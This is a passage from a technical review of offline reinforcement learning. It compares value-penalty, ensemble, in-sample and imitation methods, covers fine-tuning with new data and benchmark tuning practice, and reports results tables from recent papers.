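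In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) change the action in the target instead of subtracting a penalty. They define a lower bound as the mean of two critics' estimates minus half the gap between them, which equals the smaller estimate. The target uses an action a short distance from the policy's choice, in the direction that raises this lower bound fastest. This distance shrinks to zero over training.

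To measure value error, they ran the learned policies from 1,000 randomly selected states and compared the returns with the critic's predictions:

| Data | TD3+BC | CQL | TD3+BC with auxiliary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 132.9 | 36.2 | 17.5 |
| HalfCheetah, replay buffer | 149.8 | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained and expert | 341.4 | 32.8 | 16.4 |
| AntMaze, small | 86.4 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
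| AntMaze, medium "play" | 110.1 | 86.1 | 79.4 |
| AntMaze, large "play" | 110.9 | 65.8 | 64.3 |

The method greatly reduced value error on HalfCheetah, but on AntMaze it was barely more accurate than CQL. The AntMaze errors are very large relative to the true values, which lie between 0 and 1 when the reward is 1 at the goal. Some implementations subtract 1 from every reward, which widens the range of true values to 100 at γ = 0.99, but an error of 54 is still more than half that range.

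More accurate value estimates didn't reliably produce better policies. On HalfCheetah data from a partly trained policy, the new method's value error was 87% lower than TD3+BC's, but its score was also lower, at 46.4 compared with 48.3. On AntMaze, the new method scored 425.6 in total and CQL scored 258.8, although their value errors were similar. The ranking of actions and the imitation term in the actor's loss probably explain more of that difference than the average error does.

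Soffair and Katz use a simpler penalty. They subtract a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from the minimum that TD3+BC already uses:

y = r + γ[min Q(s′,a′) − α × (standard deviation at (s′,a′))]

For estimates of 60 and 52, the minimum is 52 and the standard deviation is 4. With α = 0.5, subtracting half the standard deviation from the minimum lowers the value used in the target to 50. Compared with TD3+BC, the best setting improved scores by an average of 11.8% on random data, 4.3% on data from partly trained policies and 6.5% on expert data. These figures use the best score reached in each run, so they may not reflect later declines.

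The researchers found that the critics disagreed less during training and interpreted this as evidence that the method reduces overestimation. But all the critics learn from the same target, which pushes them to agree whether or not that target is accurate. The paper doesn't compare the critics' values with actual returns, so the method's effect on bias remains unclear.

### Cost, tuning and failure cases

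CQL needs less compute than a large ensemble because it can use the usual pair of critics. Most of its extra computation comes from evaluating sampled actions for the penalty. In Soffair and Katz's tests, adding the CQL penalty to TD3+BC increased training time by about 20%, while their own penalty added almost nothing in most settings. SAC-N and EDAC need more compute as the number of critics grows, although a GPU can train many of them in parallel.

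Both approaches need tuning. CQL needs a suitable α, which Kumar and colleagues adjusted automatically on continuous tasks but fixed in advance on Atari. Ensemble methods need a penalty strength and a number of critics, and PBRL also needs a schedule for reducing its penalty. In Soffair and Katz's experiments, the best α was 1 for random data, 0.1 for data from partly trained policies and 0.5 for expert data. They chose these values after testing the policies in a simulator.

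CQL is most likely to be too cautious when good behaviour is rare, or when an unlogged action is close enough to the data for the critic to estimate its value accurately. Bai and colleagues designed PBRL partly for the second case, and it applies only a small penalty to a nearby action when its critics agree on the value. CQL can also be not cautious enough, as when its values diverged on Yue and colleagues' 1% samples.

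Ensembles are least useful when their critics give similar but wrong value estimates. On HalfCheetah, Soffair and Katz found little disagreement between critics with or without their penalty, and a penalty based on disagreement has little effect in that case. PBRL scored 11.0 on random HalfCheetah data, compared with 17.5 for CQL and 35.9 for MOPO, which learns a model of the environment. PBRL's results also varied widely between runs on Hopper data from a partly trained policy, where it averaged 75.3 with a standard deviation of 31.2 over five seeds.

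## Training from a replay buffer that still receives new data

An agent that keeps acting can try an action it has overrated and discover the error. But most of the transitions in its replay buffer come from older versions of its policy, and it may update its critic many times before it tries anything new. The errors that harm offline training therefore also appear in online reinforcement learning, usually in a weaker form. They also cause problems when an agent trained on a fixed log starts to act.

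### Two agents learning from the same experience

Fujimoto and colleagues' Hopper experiment paired an active agent with a passive one. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extended this "tandem" design to 57 Atari games. Both agents used Double DQN, started with different random network weights and trained on identical batches in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions in the game. The passive agent generally performed much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

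The researchers then varied the setup:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains on the active agent's Bellman targets | Still fails in all but the easiest games |
| The active agent takes more random actions | Gap narrows |
| It samples from a larger buffer | Falls behind more slowly |
| It makes more updates on the same data | Gap widens |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own actions | Gap shrinks substantially |
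| Half of its data come from its own actions | Gap disappears |

When the passive agent was trained on the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but it still played badly. Bootstrapping from its own errors therefore made the problem worse but was not the main cause.

In a stricter test, a copy of a partly trained agent learned from data generated by the original, whose policy was frozen. The copy started with the same weights as the original, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. Evaluating the frozen policy with SARSA, or with regression on observed returns, didn't prevent the collapse. Both methods gave accurate values for the actions the policy usually took but not for the others, and an agent that always picks the highest estimate can fail because of a single overrated action.

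Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive agent's failure to how networks generalise from data that rarely include alternative actions. When the passive agent used the active agent's lower layers and trained only its own final layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

### Many updates per new transition

The update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates per new transition. Standard SAC uses a ratio of 1. A higher ratio gets more out of each transition, which is useful when acting is slow or expensive, but it also lets errors grow over more updates before new data can correct them. In the earlier one-weight example of divergence, each update increased the weight by 9.8%, so twenty updates multiply it by about 6.5.

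Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, trained successfully at an update-to-data ratio of 20 by using an ensemble of critics. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten critics towards a shared target, which uses the lower estimate of two critics picked at random for each update. The actor maximises the average of all ten critics' estimates.

The number of critics in the minimum controls the bias. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions with errors between −1 and 1, one critic's highest estimate is too high by 0.82 on average. If the learner first takes the minimum over several critics for each action, the bias falls to 0.46 with two critics, 0.19 with three, and almost zero with four. Chen and colleagues prove that, under independent errors, this bias doesn't depend on the number of critics in the whole ensemble. A larger ensemble only makes the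 average estimate less noisy.

On the four-legged Ant task, the bias in SAC's value estimates with 20 updates per step fluctuated during training and differed widely between state-action pairs. REDQ's estimates were slightly too low by a nearly constant amount, which barely affects the ranking of actions. REDQ also learned much faster than SAC at either update ratio. However, REDQ requires training ten critics, and *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) investigates ways to use fewer.

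Another remedy is to reset the networks periodically and retrain them from the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues proposed this in 2022 because they thought agents overfitted to their early experience, a problem they called primacy bias. A reset discards accumulated errors, and the new network starts with a larger and more varied buffer than the old one did. A reset also discards everything useful the network has learned, so the method depends on keeping past data.

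Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, questioned the overfitting explanation. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a simple control task, trained SAC on them for 25,000 to 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. The value estimates diverged even on the transitions in the buffer, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. Agents given more initial updates took longer to start learning, but many runs recovered after enough new data.

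Penalising the actor for departing from the stored actions greatly reduced the divergence, which suggests that unsupported actions triggered it. The researchers suspect that Adam's running averages then made it worse. Weight decay and dropout helped, but not enough.

Their solution was to divide the critic's feature vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), for example. Since the resulting vector always has length 1, a value estimate can't exceed the length of the final layer's weight vector, however unusual the action is. This prevented divergence in the test with 1,000 transitions. On a larger set of control tasks, the normalised critic with 8 updates per step did about as well as SAC with resets and 32 updates per step.

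### Repeating an action after a reward

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts with a real reward. In a typical Atari network, all actions share the layers that process the image, and each action has its own output. Successive images look similar, so raising the value of an action in one state also raises its value in the next.

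Suppose action a earns a positive reward r in state s and leads to s′. The loop then has three steps:

1. The reward raises Q(s,a), and generalisation raises Q(s′,a).
2. The maximum at s′ is now more likely to select a.
3. The target becomes r + γQ(s′,a), which raises Q(s,a) again.

If training replays this transition repeatedly, always selects a, and keeps the two values equal, each round replaces Q with r + γQ. The fixed point is

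Q = r/(1−γ)

For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100, as if the agent collected the reward on every step forever. If the agent receives the reward once and nothing afterward, the true value is 1.

The limit r/(1−γ) assumes that Q(s,a) and Q(s′,a) rise equally, so it isn't a general bound on Q-learning's error. If Q(s′,a) is always c times Q(s,a), the fixed point is r/(1−γc), which is only about 9.2 when c = 0.9. If c is above 1/γ, the values grow without limit, as in the one-weight example.

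In the game Alien, the action with the highest value at the next state matched the stored action unusually often. This fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, because repeating a movement is often the right choice. To test this, Chen and colleagues barred the target from selecting the same action again after a positive reward. Scores clearly improved on Alien. On Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout the difference was small, and the unrestricted version was sometimes slightly better. The rule also excludes the repeated action when that action really is best.

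The full algorithm also uses an ensemble and resets any layer in which a few weights have become much larger than the rest. The resets gave a clear benefit only on Alien. With resets, performance on BankHeist kept improving as the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 8, but performance on Breakout was best with few updates per step.

### Wider policies query more of the critic

SAC adds a bonus for the policy's randomness, or entropy, to the reward. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also makes the policy sample more actions that the buffer's data doesn't support when SAC computes targets.

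Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a one-state task with actions between −5 and 5. The reward has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2. They filled the buffer with actions between −3 and 0 and allowed no new data, so it contained no evidence about the peak at 2.

With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the critic overestimated actions outside the data, but the policy was narrow enough to settle on the left peak. At 0.15, the policy initially covered the whole range. The critic's targets then included the overestimated actions, the values diverged, and the policy drifted to the right, away from both peaks.

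Since the buffer was fixed, this is strictly an offline failure. Whether an acting agent would correct the overestimates in time depends on how many updates it makes before it tries the overestimated actions. The researchers used layer normalisation in their larger experiments with SAC, and note that it stops the divergence but does not fully solve the problem of unsupported actions.

### Starting to act after offline training

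Offline training can give an agent a useful policy before it acts, and online training can then improve the policy. However, performance often drops sharply when online training begins.

Excessive pessimism is one reason a pretrained policy can get worse when it starts training on new data. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 50, but CQL's penalty on the policy's actions has lowered the critic's estimate for it to 10. The agent then tries another action, worth 20, and the new data raise the estimate for that action to 20. The actor moves towards the new action, even though it is worth 30 less than the usual one. The policy recovers only after the agent corrects its estimate for the usual action.

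Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits this problem with a floor. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, give its penalty as

α(E_π[max(Q(s,a), V^μ(s))] − E_β[Q(s,a)])

Here V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy, which the logged returns can estimate. If Q(s,a) is above V^μ(s), the penalty lowers it as in CQL. If it is below, the maximum equals V^μ(s), which doesn't depend on the critic, so the penalty stops pushing. (Other updates can still lower the estimate.)

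If the reference value in the example is 25, the penalty wouldn't push the usual action's estimate below 25. The action worth 20 would then no longer look better than the usual action, though an action worth 30 still could. The floor therefore gives some protection against switching to actions worse than the reference policy, but it doesn't prevent every bad switch.

Mixing old and new data helps because the log may contain rewards that the agent would take a long time to find by exploring, while new data show what happens when the current policy acts. RLPD, a 2023 method from Ball and colleagues, skips offline training and runs SAC with half of each batch from the log and half from new experience. It also uses layer normalisation and an ensemble of critics.

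Sampling the two sources separately matters most at the beginning. If the log has a million transitions and the agent has collected 5,000, a uniformly sampled batch of 256 contains about one new transition, while RLPD's batch contains 128.

### Recent methods for the transition

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, tested how well pretrained agents survive a switch to ordinary SAC. Before fine-tuning, each agent collected 5,000 transitions with its pretrained policy, and half of every later batch came from new data. Performance still dropped sharply for Cal-QL in three of four D4RL tasks, for IQL in four of six, and for TD3+BC in five of six. A floor on pessimism and an even mix of data were therefore not enough.

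SMAC changes the critic's slopes during offline training. Under SAC's objective, the best policy is proportional to exp(Q/α). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action gives

slope of log π(a|s) = (slope of Q(s,a))/α

SMAC uses a diffusion model to estimate the left-hand side, the slope of log π, for good logged actions. It then penalises the critic when its slopes don't match this estimate up to a learned scale factor. If good actions cluster around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope of log π at 0.4 is −20, so the critic's value should fall as the action moves further from 0.2. Unlike CQL's penalty, this gives the actor a direction to move in.

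SMAC's performance did not initially drop on any of the six tasks when the researchers switched to SAC or TD3. Its total shortfall during fine-tuning was 34–58% lower than the best competitor's on four tasks. SMAC also used a different optimiser, Muon, and its results were worse with Adam. Its offline training took about three times as long as IQL's.

RankQ instead trains the critic to rank actions by value. In states from successful episodes, the logged action should rank highest, followed by the same action with a little noise, the same action with more noise, and a random action. The logged action should also rank above one taken from an unrelated state. The loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(Q_worse − Q_better)). This is 2.13 when the better action's value is 2 points too low to tie, but only 0.13 when it is 2 points ahead, so pairs already ranked correctly generally have little effect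 on training.

Choi and Xu fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on three simulated tasks, with 200 logged episodes and 800 new ones per task. RankQ's success rates exceeded the next best method's by 9.5, 40.7 and 64.3 percentage points. RLPD did poorly, probably because failures made up about 80% of the log on two of the tasks.

With more data, the gap between RankQ and Cal-QL was 13.7 points in simulation and smaller on a real robot. An early version of the RankQ policy stacked cubes successfully in 64 of 72 trials, compared with 61 for Cal-QL and 31 for the original model. The final RankQ policy also succeeded in 61. RankQ's ranking assumes that actions closer to a successful one are better on average, which may not hold when a task can be done in several distinct ways.

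The average value error can hide the mistakes that do the most damage. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measured errors on new data after 100,000 online steps of Walker2d. The errors of ENOTO, one of the four methods tested, averaged only 6 but had a standard deviation of about 123. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, was between 8.5 and 9 for all four methods, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. On a Hopper dataset, errors tended to be larger for transitions further from the logged data.

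Their method, LAROO, replaces the squared TD loss with

exp(−|x|/b) + |x|/b − 1

where x is the TD error and b adapts to the spread of recent TD errors. The loss is close to quadratic for small errors and close to linear for large ones. With b = 10, a TD error of 100 pulls on the critic about 10 times as hard as an error of 1, compared with 100 times under a squared loss. LAROO also takes the minimum over a random subset of critics, as REDQ does.

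LAROO and BOORL started from the same offline policies. Over 100,000 online steps, LAROO's total score across 15 locomotion datasets rose by 550, and BOORL's rose by 355. The adaptive b uses TD errors as a proxy for value errors, which is unreliable when errors in the estimate and its target partly cancel.

The best mix of old and new data also seems to vary by task. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROAD*, compared fixed shares of logged data with a method that chooses the share during training. These are average scores over 24 tasks, starting from IQL:

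| Logged share of each batch | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54.1 |
| 10% | 62.2 |
| 20% | 57.3 |
| 30% | 58.7 |
| 40% | 56.5 |
| 50% | 56.3 |
| Chosen by ROAD | 72.0 |

ROAD tries shares between 10% and 50% and favours those that have recently scored well. The score is how much higher the critic values the policy's actions than the logged ones at logged states, minus the same difference for newly collected data, where a large difference may indicate overestimation. Both parts depend on the critic, so the score can be misleading if the log is too small to keep the critic's values accurate. The results come from four random seeds, so some of the differences between fixed shares are probably noise, but they give little support to always using an even split.

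### How much new data repairs a critic

The clearest figures come from the tandem experiments, where making 10–20% of the data self-generated removed much of the gap and 50% removed all of it. These are shares of each batch, and the agents kept collecting data throughout training, so the percentages can't be converted into a number of transitions. In the SMAC tests, most pretrained agents got worse at first even though half of each batch was new. Early new data come mostly from the pretrained policy, so they contain little evidence about other actions that policy might switch to.

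More logged data may not keep fine-tuning from undoing what an agent learned offline. In two environments, de Lara and Shkurti enlarged the log until offline training could produce optimal policies, but fine-tuning still quickly undid what the agents had learned. On the robot tasks, Cal-QL didn't improve consistently with 800 new episodes, but it did improve in the larger experiment, which had more logged data and more new data.

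Most of these experiments measure returns, which can recover while many value estimates are still wrong. Guo and colleagues measured value errors and found extreme ones after 100,000 new steps, but the actions they measured changed as the policy changed. Testing directly whether new data correct these errors would require tracking the errors for a fixed set of unlogged actions as the data arrive, which none of these experiments did.

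## How the methods compare when tuned and tested alike

Researchers usually tune offline methods by running the trained policies in a simulator and keeping the setting that scores best, which someone who has only a log can't do. The practice also makes published scores hard to compare, because they depend on how many settings each team tried. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* calls tuning for each dataset overly optimistic for this reason, and uses one configuration for each group of tasks.

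Tuning can raise a method's score as much as a new algorithm can. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reran two existing methods on a large simulated maze with a higher discount factor. ReBRAC's score rose from 81 to 95.9, and flow Q-learning's rose from 79 to 88.1.

### Rankings with a limited number of test runs

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count the test runs as part of the cost of a method. Their protocol works like this:

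1. Draw 20 settings at random from a range that stays the same for every dataset, and train a policy with each.
2. Pick eight of these policies at random.
3. Test the eight one episode at a time, using a bandit algorithm that favours policies with high or uncertain average returns.
4. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

Steps 2 to 4 were repeated 500 times for each of ten methods on nine D4RL datasets. No method did well on every dataset. ReBRAC ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and did worse than plain imitation.

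This protocol tunes and tests all methods the same way, but each method keeps its own architecture. The earlier ablation of ReBRAC suggests that much of its lead over TD3+BC comes from network depth and layer normalisation.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and several erratic ones score 100 on 30% of episodes and 40 on the rest, for an average of 58. After one episode each, a single erratic policy has a 30% chance of outscoring the steady one, and with three erratic policies the chance that at least one does is 66%. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor" policies among those ReBRAC trained on Hopper, and the quality of the selected policy dipped while the bandit was trying each policy for the first time. Fellows and colleagues found that on Walker2d this kind of bandit did not catch up with their offline selection method within the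 number of episodes they tested.

Jackson and colleagues also published scores from a check of their reimplementations, separate from the tuning comparison. Averaging these over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d shows how strongly the ranking depends on the log:

| Method | Random behaviour | Replay buffer of a partly trained policy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.7 | 28.7 | 103.7 |
| TD3+BC | 6.9 | 58.1 | 105.9 |
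| ReBRAC | 14.2 | 72.1 | 109.0 |
| IQL | 8.1 | 66.7 | 104.8 |
| CQL | 20.6 | 79.1 | 2.4 |
| SAC-N | 24.6 | 80.5 | 65.3 |
| EDAC | 13.8 | 81.3 | 28.7 |

CQL and the two ensemble methods did best on the replay buffers, where the logs cover many actions. On expert logs, CQL failed completely and the ensembles were unreliable, while every method that stays close to the logged actions scored above 100. Different settings might have prevented some of these failures, but would have been hard to find without a simulator.

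### Rankings after extensive tuning

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets for *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. To tune the methods, they tried about 200 settings for most combinations of method and dataset. They also ran the original implementations with published or recommended settings on 49 of the datasets. BCQ beat IQL in those runs, but IQL did better after tuning.

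Most of the improvement on continuous-control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. The choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of the combinations, so running five seeds of a badly tuned baseline doesn't make a comparison fair.

The best methods overall did not use a critic. ACT, which imitates short sequences of logged actions, did best on continuous-control tasks, and ordinary imitation restricted to the better trajectories did best on Atari. CQL came last on continuous control but third on Atari. IQL did best on data from reinforcement-learning agents, and BCQ did best on data from scripted controllers.

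In this study a score of 1 means matching the log's average return, and one of the two summary measures does not count any return above that. This favours imitation, although ACT and filtered imitation also led on the other measure. The Atari logs contained only 100,000 states per game, so the result may not hold for larger logs.

Comparing default settings is more useful for someone who can't test policies. Across 25 environments, the defaults in a popular software library gave a typical score of 0.47. Omi and colleagues instead used the median of the settings that had worked well in other environments, which raised the score to 0.70 without any trials in the new environment. Full tuning reached 0.93.

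### Is the critic the main problem?

A good critic doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy also has to use the critic's values and work in states that the log doesn't contain. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these problems by training the critic first and the policy afterwards, and varying the amount of data for each independently. If extra data helps only when it is used to train the policy, the critic is probably not what limits performance.

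They combined three ways of training a critic with three ways of extracting a policy from it. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the weighted imitation that IQL uses. DDPG+BC follows the critic's slope with an imitation penalty, much like TD3+BC. The third method samples candidates from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest estimate. These are some of the scores, averaged over all the data sizes:

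| Task | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | Offline SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large AntMaze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze | Offline SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Walker task, changing the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while changing the critic made almost no difference. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. One reason is that AWR can only average logged actions, so it can't move beyond their range. Another is that a few transitions can dominate its training, since one weighted e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one weighted e².

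Large AntMaze was the exception. Rewards there are rare and far away, and no extraction method could make up for the one-step critic.

One study tested how policies act in unfamiliar states by letting trained IQL agents continue learning online on six D4RL tasks and measuring how far each policy's actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the gap shrank in states the policy itself visited but stayed flat in logged states. Data with broader coverage generally helped more than data with better actions. Nudging each action up the critic's gradient at deployment also improved scores on many tasks, so the critic contained useful information the policy had not learned.

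All three critics avoid evaluating the learned policy's actions during training, which removes the main way overestimates enter the targets. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that critic errors are harmless, only that policy extraction is often the next thing to fix once this source of overestimation is removed.

AWR can still be useful as part of a larger objective. Jackson and colleagues replaced the plain imitation term in ReBRAC's actor with an advantage-weighted one and kept the critic's gradient. The combination beat ReBRAC at every number of test episodes on six of nine datasets, and IQL on seven.

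In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that extraction matters. They trained a flow policy purely by imitation, then used a separate critic to choose among its proposed actions at run time. With an IQL critic, average success over 30 tasks was 68.5%, compared with 47.9% when the critic guided the policy's training and the policy proposed a single action. Most of this gain seems to come from choosing among several proposals. On a button puzzle, the critic-guided policy succeeded 32% of the time with one action and up to 72% with several to choose from, while the imitation policy reached 78%.

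But the critic mattered too. With the same imitation policy on a task with two cubes, success was 79% with an IQL critic, 61% with ordinary Q-learning and 26% with a critic that combines the values of shorter routes. Maximisation bias also returned as the number of candidates grew. In a separate test on this task, success with the IQL critic rose from 5% with one candidate to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32, so the number of candidates also needs tuning.

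Park and colleagues' 2025 experiments on backup length also limit the earlier conclusion. On long tasks, shortening the bootstrapping chain often improved results even with very large logs, which suggests that critic error was still hurting performance.

### What the benchmarks can still distinguish

In Jackson and colleagues' runs on D4RL's Walker2d data from partly trained and expert policies, TD3+BC, IQL and ReBRAC all scored between 110 and 112, while plain imitation scored 108. A new method has little room to show an improvement on this data, and *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024.

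Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) introduced OGBench, which has 85 datasets across eight types of environment. Its tasks test whether an agent can join parts of different trajectories, plan over long horizons and cope with random outcomes. Some tasks use images instead of exact positions. The original tasks ask the agent to reach specified goals, and researchers have since added versions with ordinary rewards. These tasks separate methods much better. On the button puzzle, Lin and colleagues' imitation policy succeeded 1% of the time with a single action, while their best method succeeded 87%.

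Other benchmarks use data from different sources. RoboMimic contains human demonstrations, and D5RL mixes scripted, human-controlled and playful behaviour. Omi and colleagues found that rankings on one source of data poorly predicted rankings on another. The choice of best method is also less reliable with fewer datasets. In random samples of 10 to 15 of their continuous-control datasets, the best method differed from the best method overall 21–25% of the time. With 25 datasets, this fell to about 10%.

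### Critics for robot foundation models

Several recent systems use critics to improve vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these systems are designed to avoid scoring actions that no robot has taken.

RECAP, the training method in *π\*0.6* (2025), takes the most cautious approach to this. It trains a value function on collected trajectories and uses it to label each logged action as having a high or low advantage. The robot model then learns by imitation with the label as an extra input, as *ExToken* (2026) explains, and at run time it can favour the kind of action labelled "high". Training never uses the critic's gradient to update the policy. In the version that *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used as a baseline, the value function also predicts a distribution over 201 bins between −1 and 0,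 so its estimates can't diverge.

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains a shared model from the experience of a fleet of robots. It adapts IQL to predict a distribution of values and keeps the in-sample targets.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OVOGO*, also bootstrap only from logged actions, but they need the critic to compare new actions that the robot model proposes. They add several safeguards:

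- The target uses a lower quantile of the predicted values when the prediction is more uncertain.
- A ranking loss like RankQ's compares logged actions with made-up ones, which never receive Bellman targets.
- The ranking loss switches off once two values differ by 1, the full range of possible returns.
- The policy learns from a proposed action only if every critic agrees on whether it is better or worse than the average proposal.

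Without the ranking, the in-sample critic raised success on a set of two-armed tasks only from 60.7% to 61.0%, while the full method reached 68.2%. A ranking loss with weaker limits gave 63.2%. On a real block-stacking task, the full method succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and RECAP in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The OVOGO experiments don't compare the critic's values with actual returns. Yang and colleagues checked the frozen critic by using it to choose among proposals from the final policy, which raised success from 68.2% to 70.4%. The critic's ranking was therefore still useful, but its values could have been far too high.

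In *Robo-ValueRL*, Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) criticise evaluations of robot systems for mainly reporting success rates without examining the learned values. Their value function is trained without bootstrapping to predict progress through the task on a scale from 0 to 1. One test measures how often the estimate rises from one stage of a task to the next. This can reveal a critic that puts stages in the wrong order, but it can't detect overestimation. Estimates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for three successive stages would pass perfectly even if the true values were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

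A much smaller project, *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, did compare its critics' value estimates with logged returns. The estimates were generally higher, with CQL's the closest, though some of the gap could be real improvement over the logged behavior.

### The method families side by side

The training times below are for a million updates on HalfCheetah on one GPU, using Jackson and colleagues' fast implementations. CQL took 10 minutes to train with their code and 180 minutes with an older library, so the implementation can affect training time more than the choice of algorithm does.

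| Family | What it changes | Cost | Typical failure | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy constraints (TD3+BC, ReBRAC) | Keeps the policy near logged actions | 3–7 minutes; the strength needs tuning | Copies poor behaviour if too strong, overestimates if too weak | ReBRAC led at some test budget on 5 of 9 datasets (Jackson and colleagues) |
| In-sample learning (IQL) | Uses only logged actions in targets | 4 minutes | Undervalues rare good actions; AWR can waste a good critic | IQL led at some test budget on 4 of 9 datasets (Jackson and colleagues) |
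| Value penalties (CQL) | Lowers estimates for actions outside the data | 10 minutes; sensitive to settings | Can collapse on narrow expert logs | Third on Atari, last on continuous control (Omi and colleagues) |
| Critic ensembles (SAC-N, EDAC) | Uses the lowest of several estimates | 8–21 minutes | Critics share the same error | Strong on replay buffers, unreliable on expert logs (Jackson and colleagues) |
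| Longer backups | Bootstraps less often | Needs large logs | Inherits the value of poor logged actions | Better scaling on several long tasks (Park and colleagues, 2025) |
| Layer normalisation | Limits how far an update spreads to distant actions | Almost no extra time | Stable values can still be wrong | ReBRAC fell from 75.3 to 0 on AntMaze without it (Tarasov and colleagues) |
| Choosing among imitated actions | Uses the critic only at run time | More computation per action | Can't find actions the policy never proposes | Average success of 68.5% against 47.9% (Lin and colleagues) |
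| Imitation alone | Removes the critic | 2 minutes for the simplest form | Limited by the quality of the log | First on both continuous control and Atari (Omi and colleagues) |
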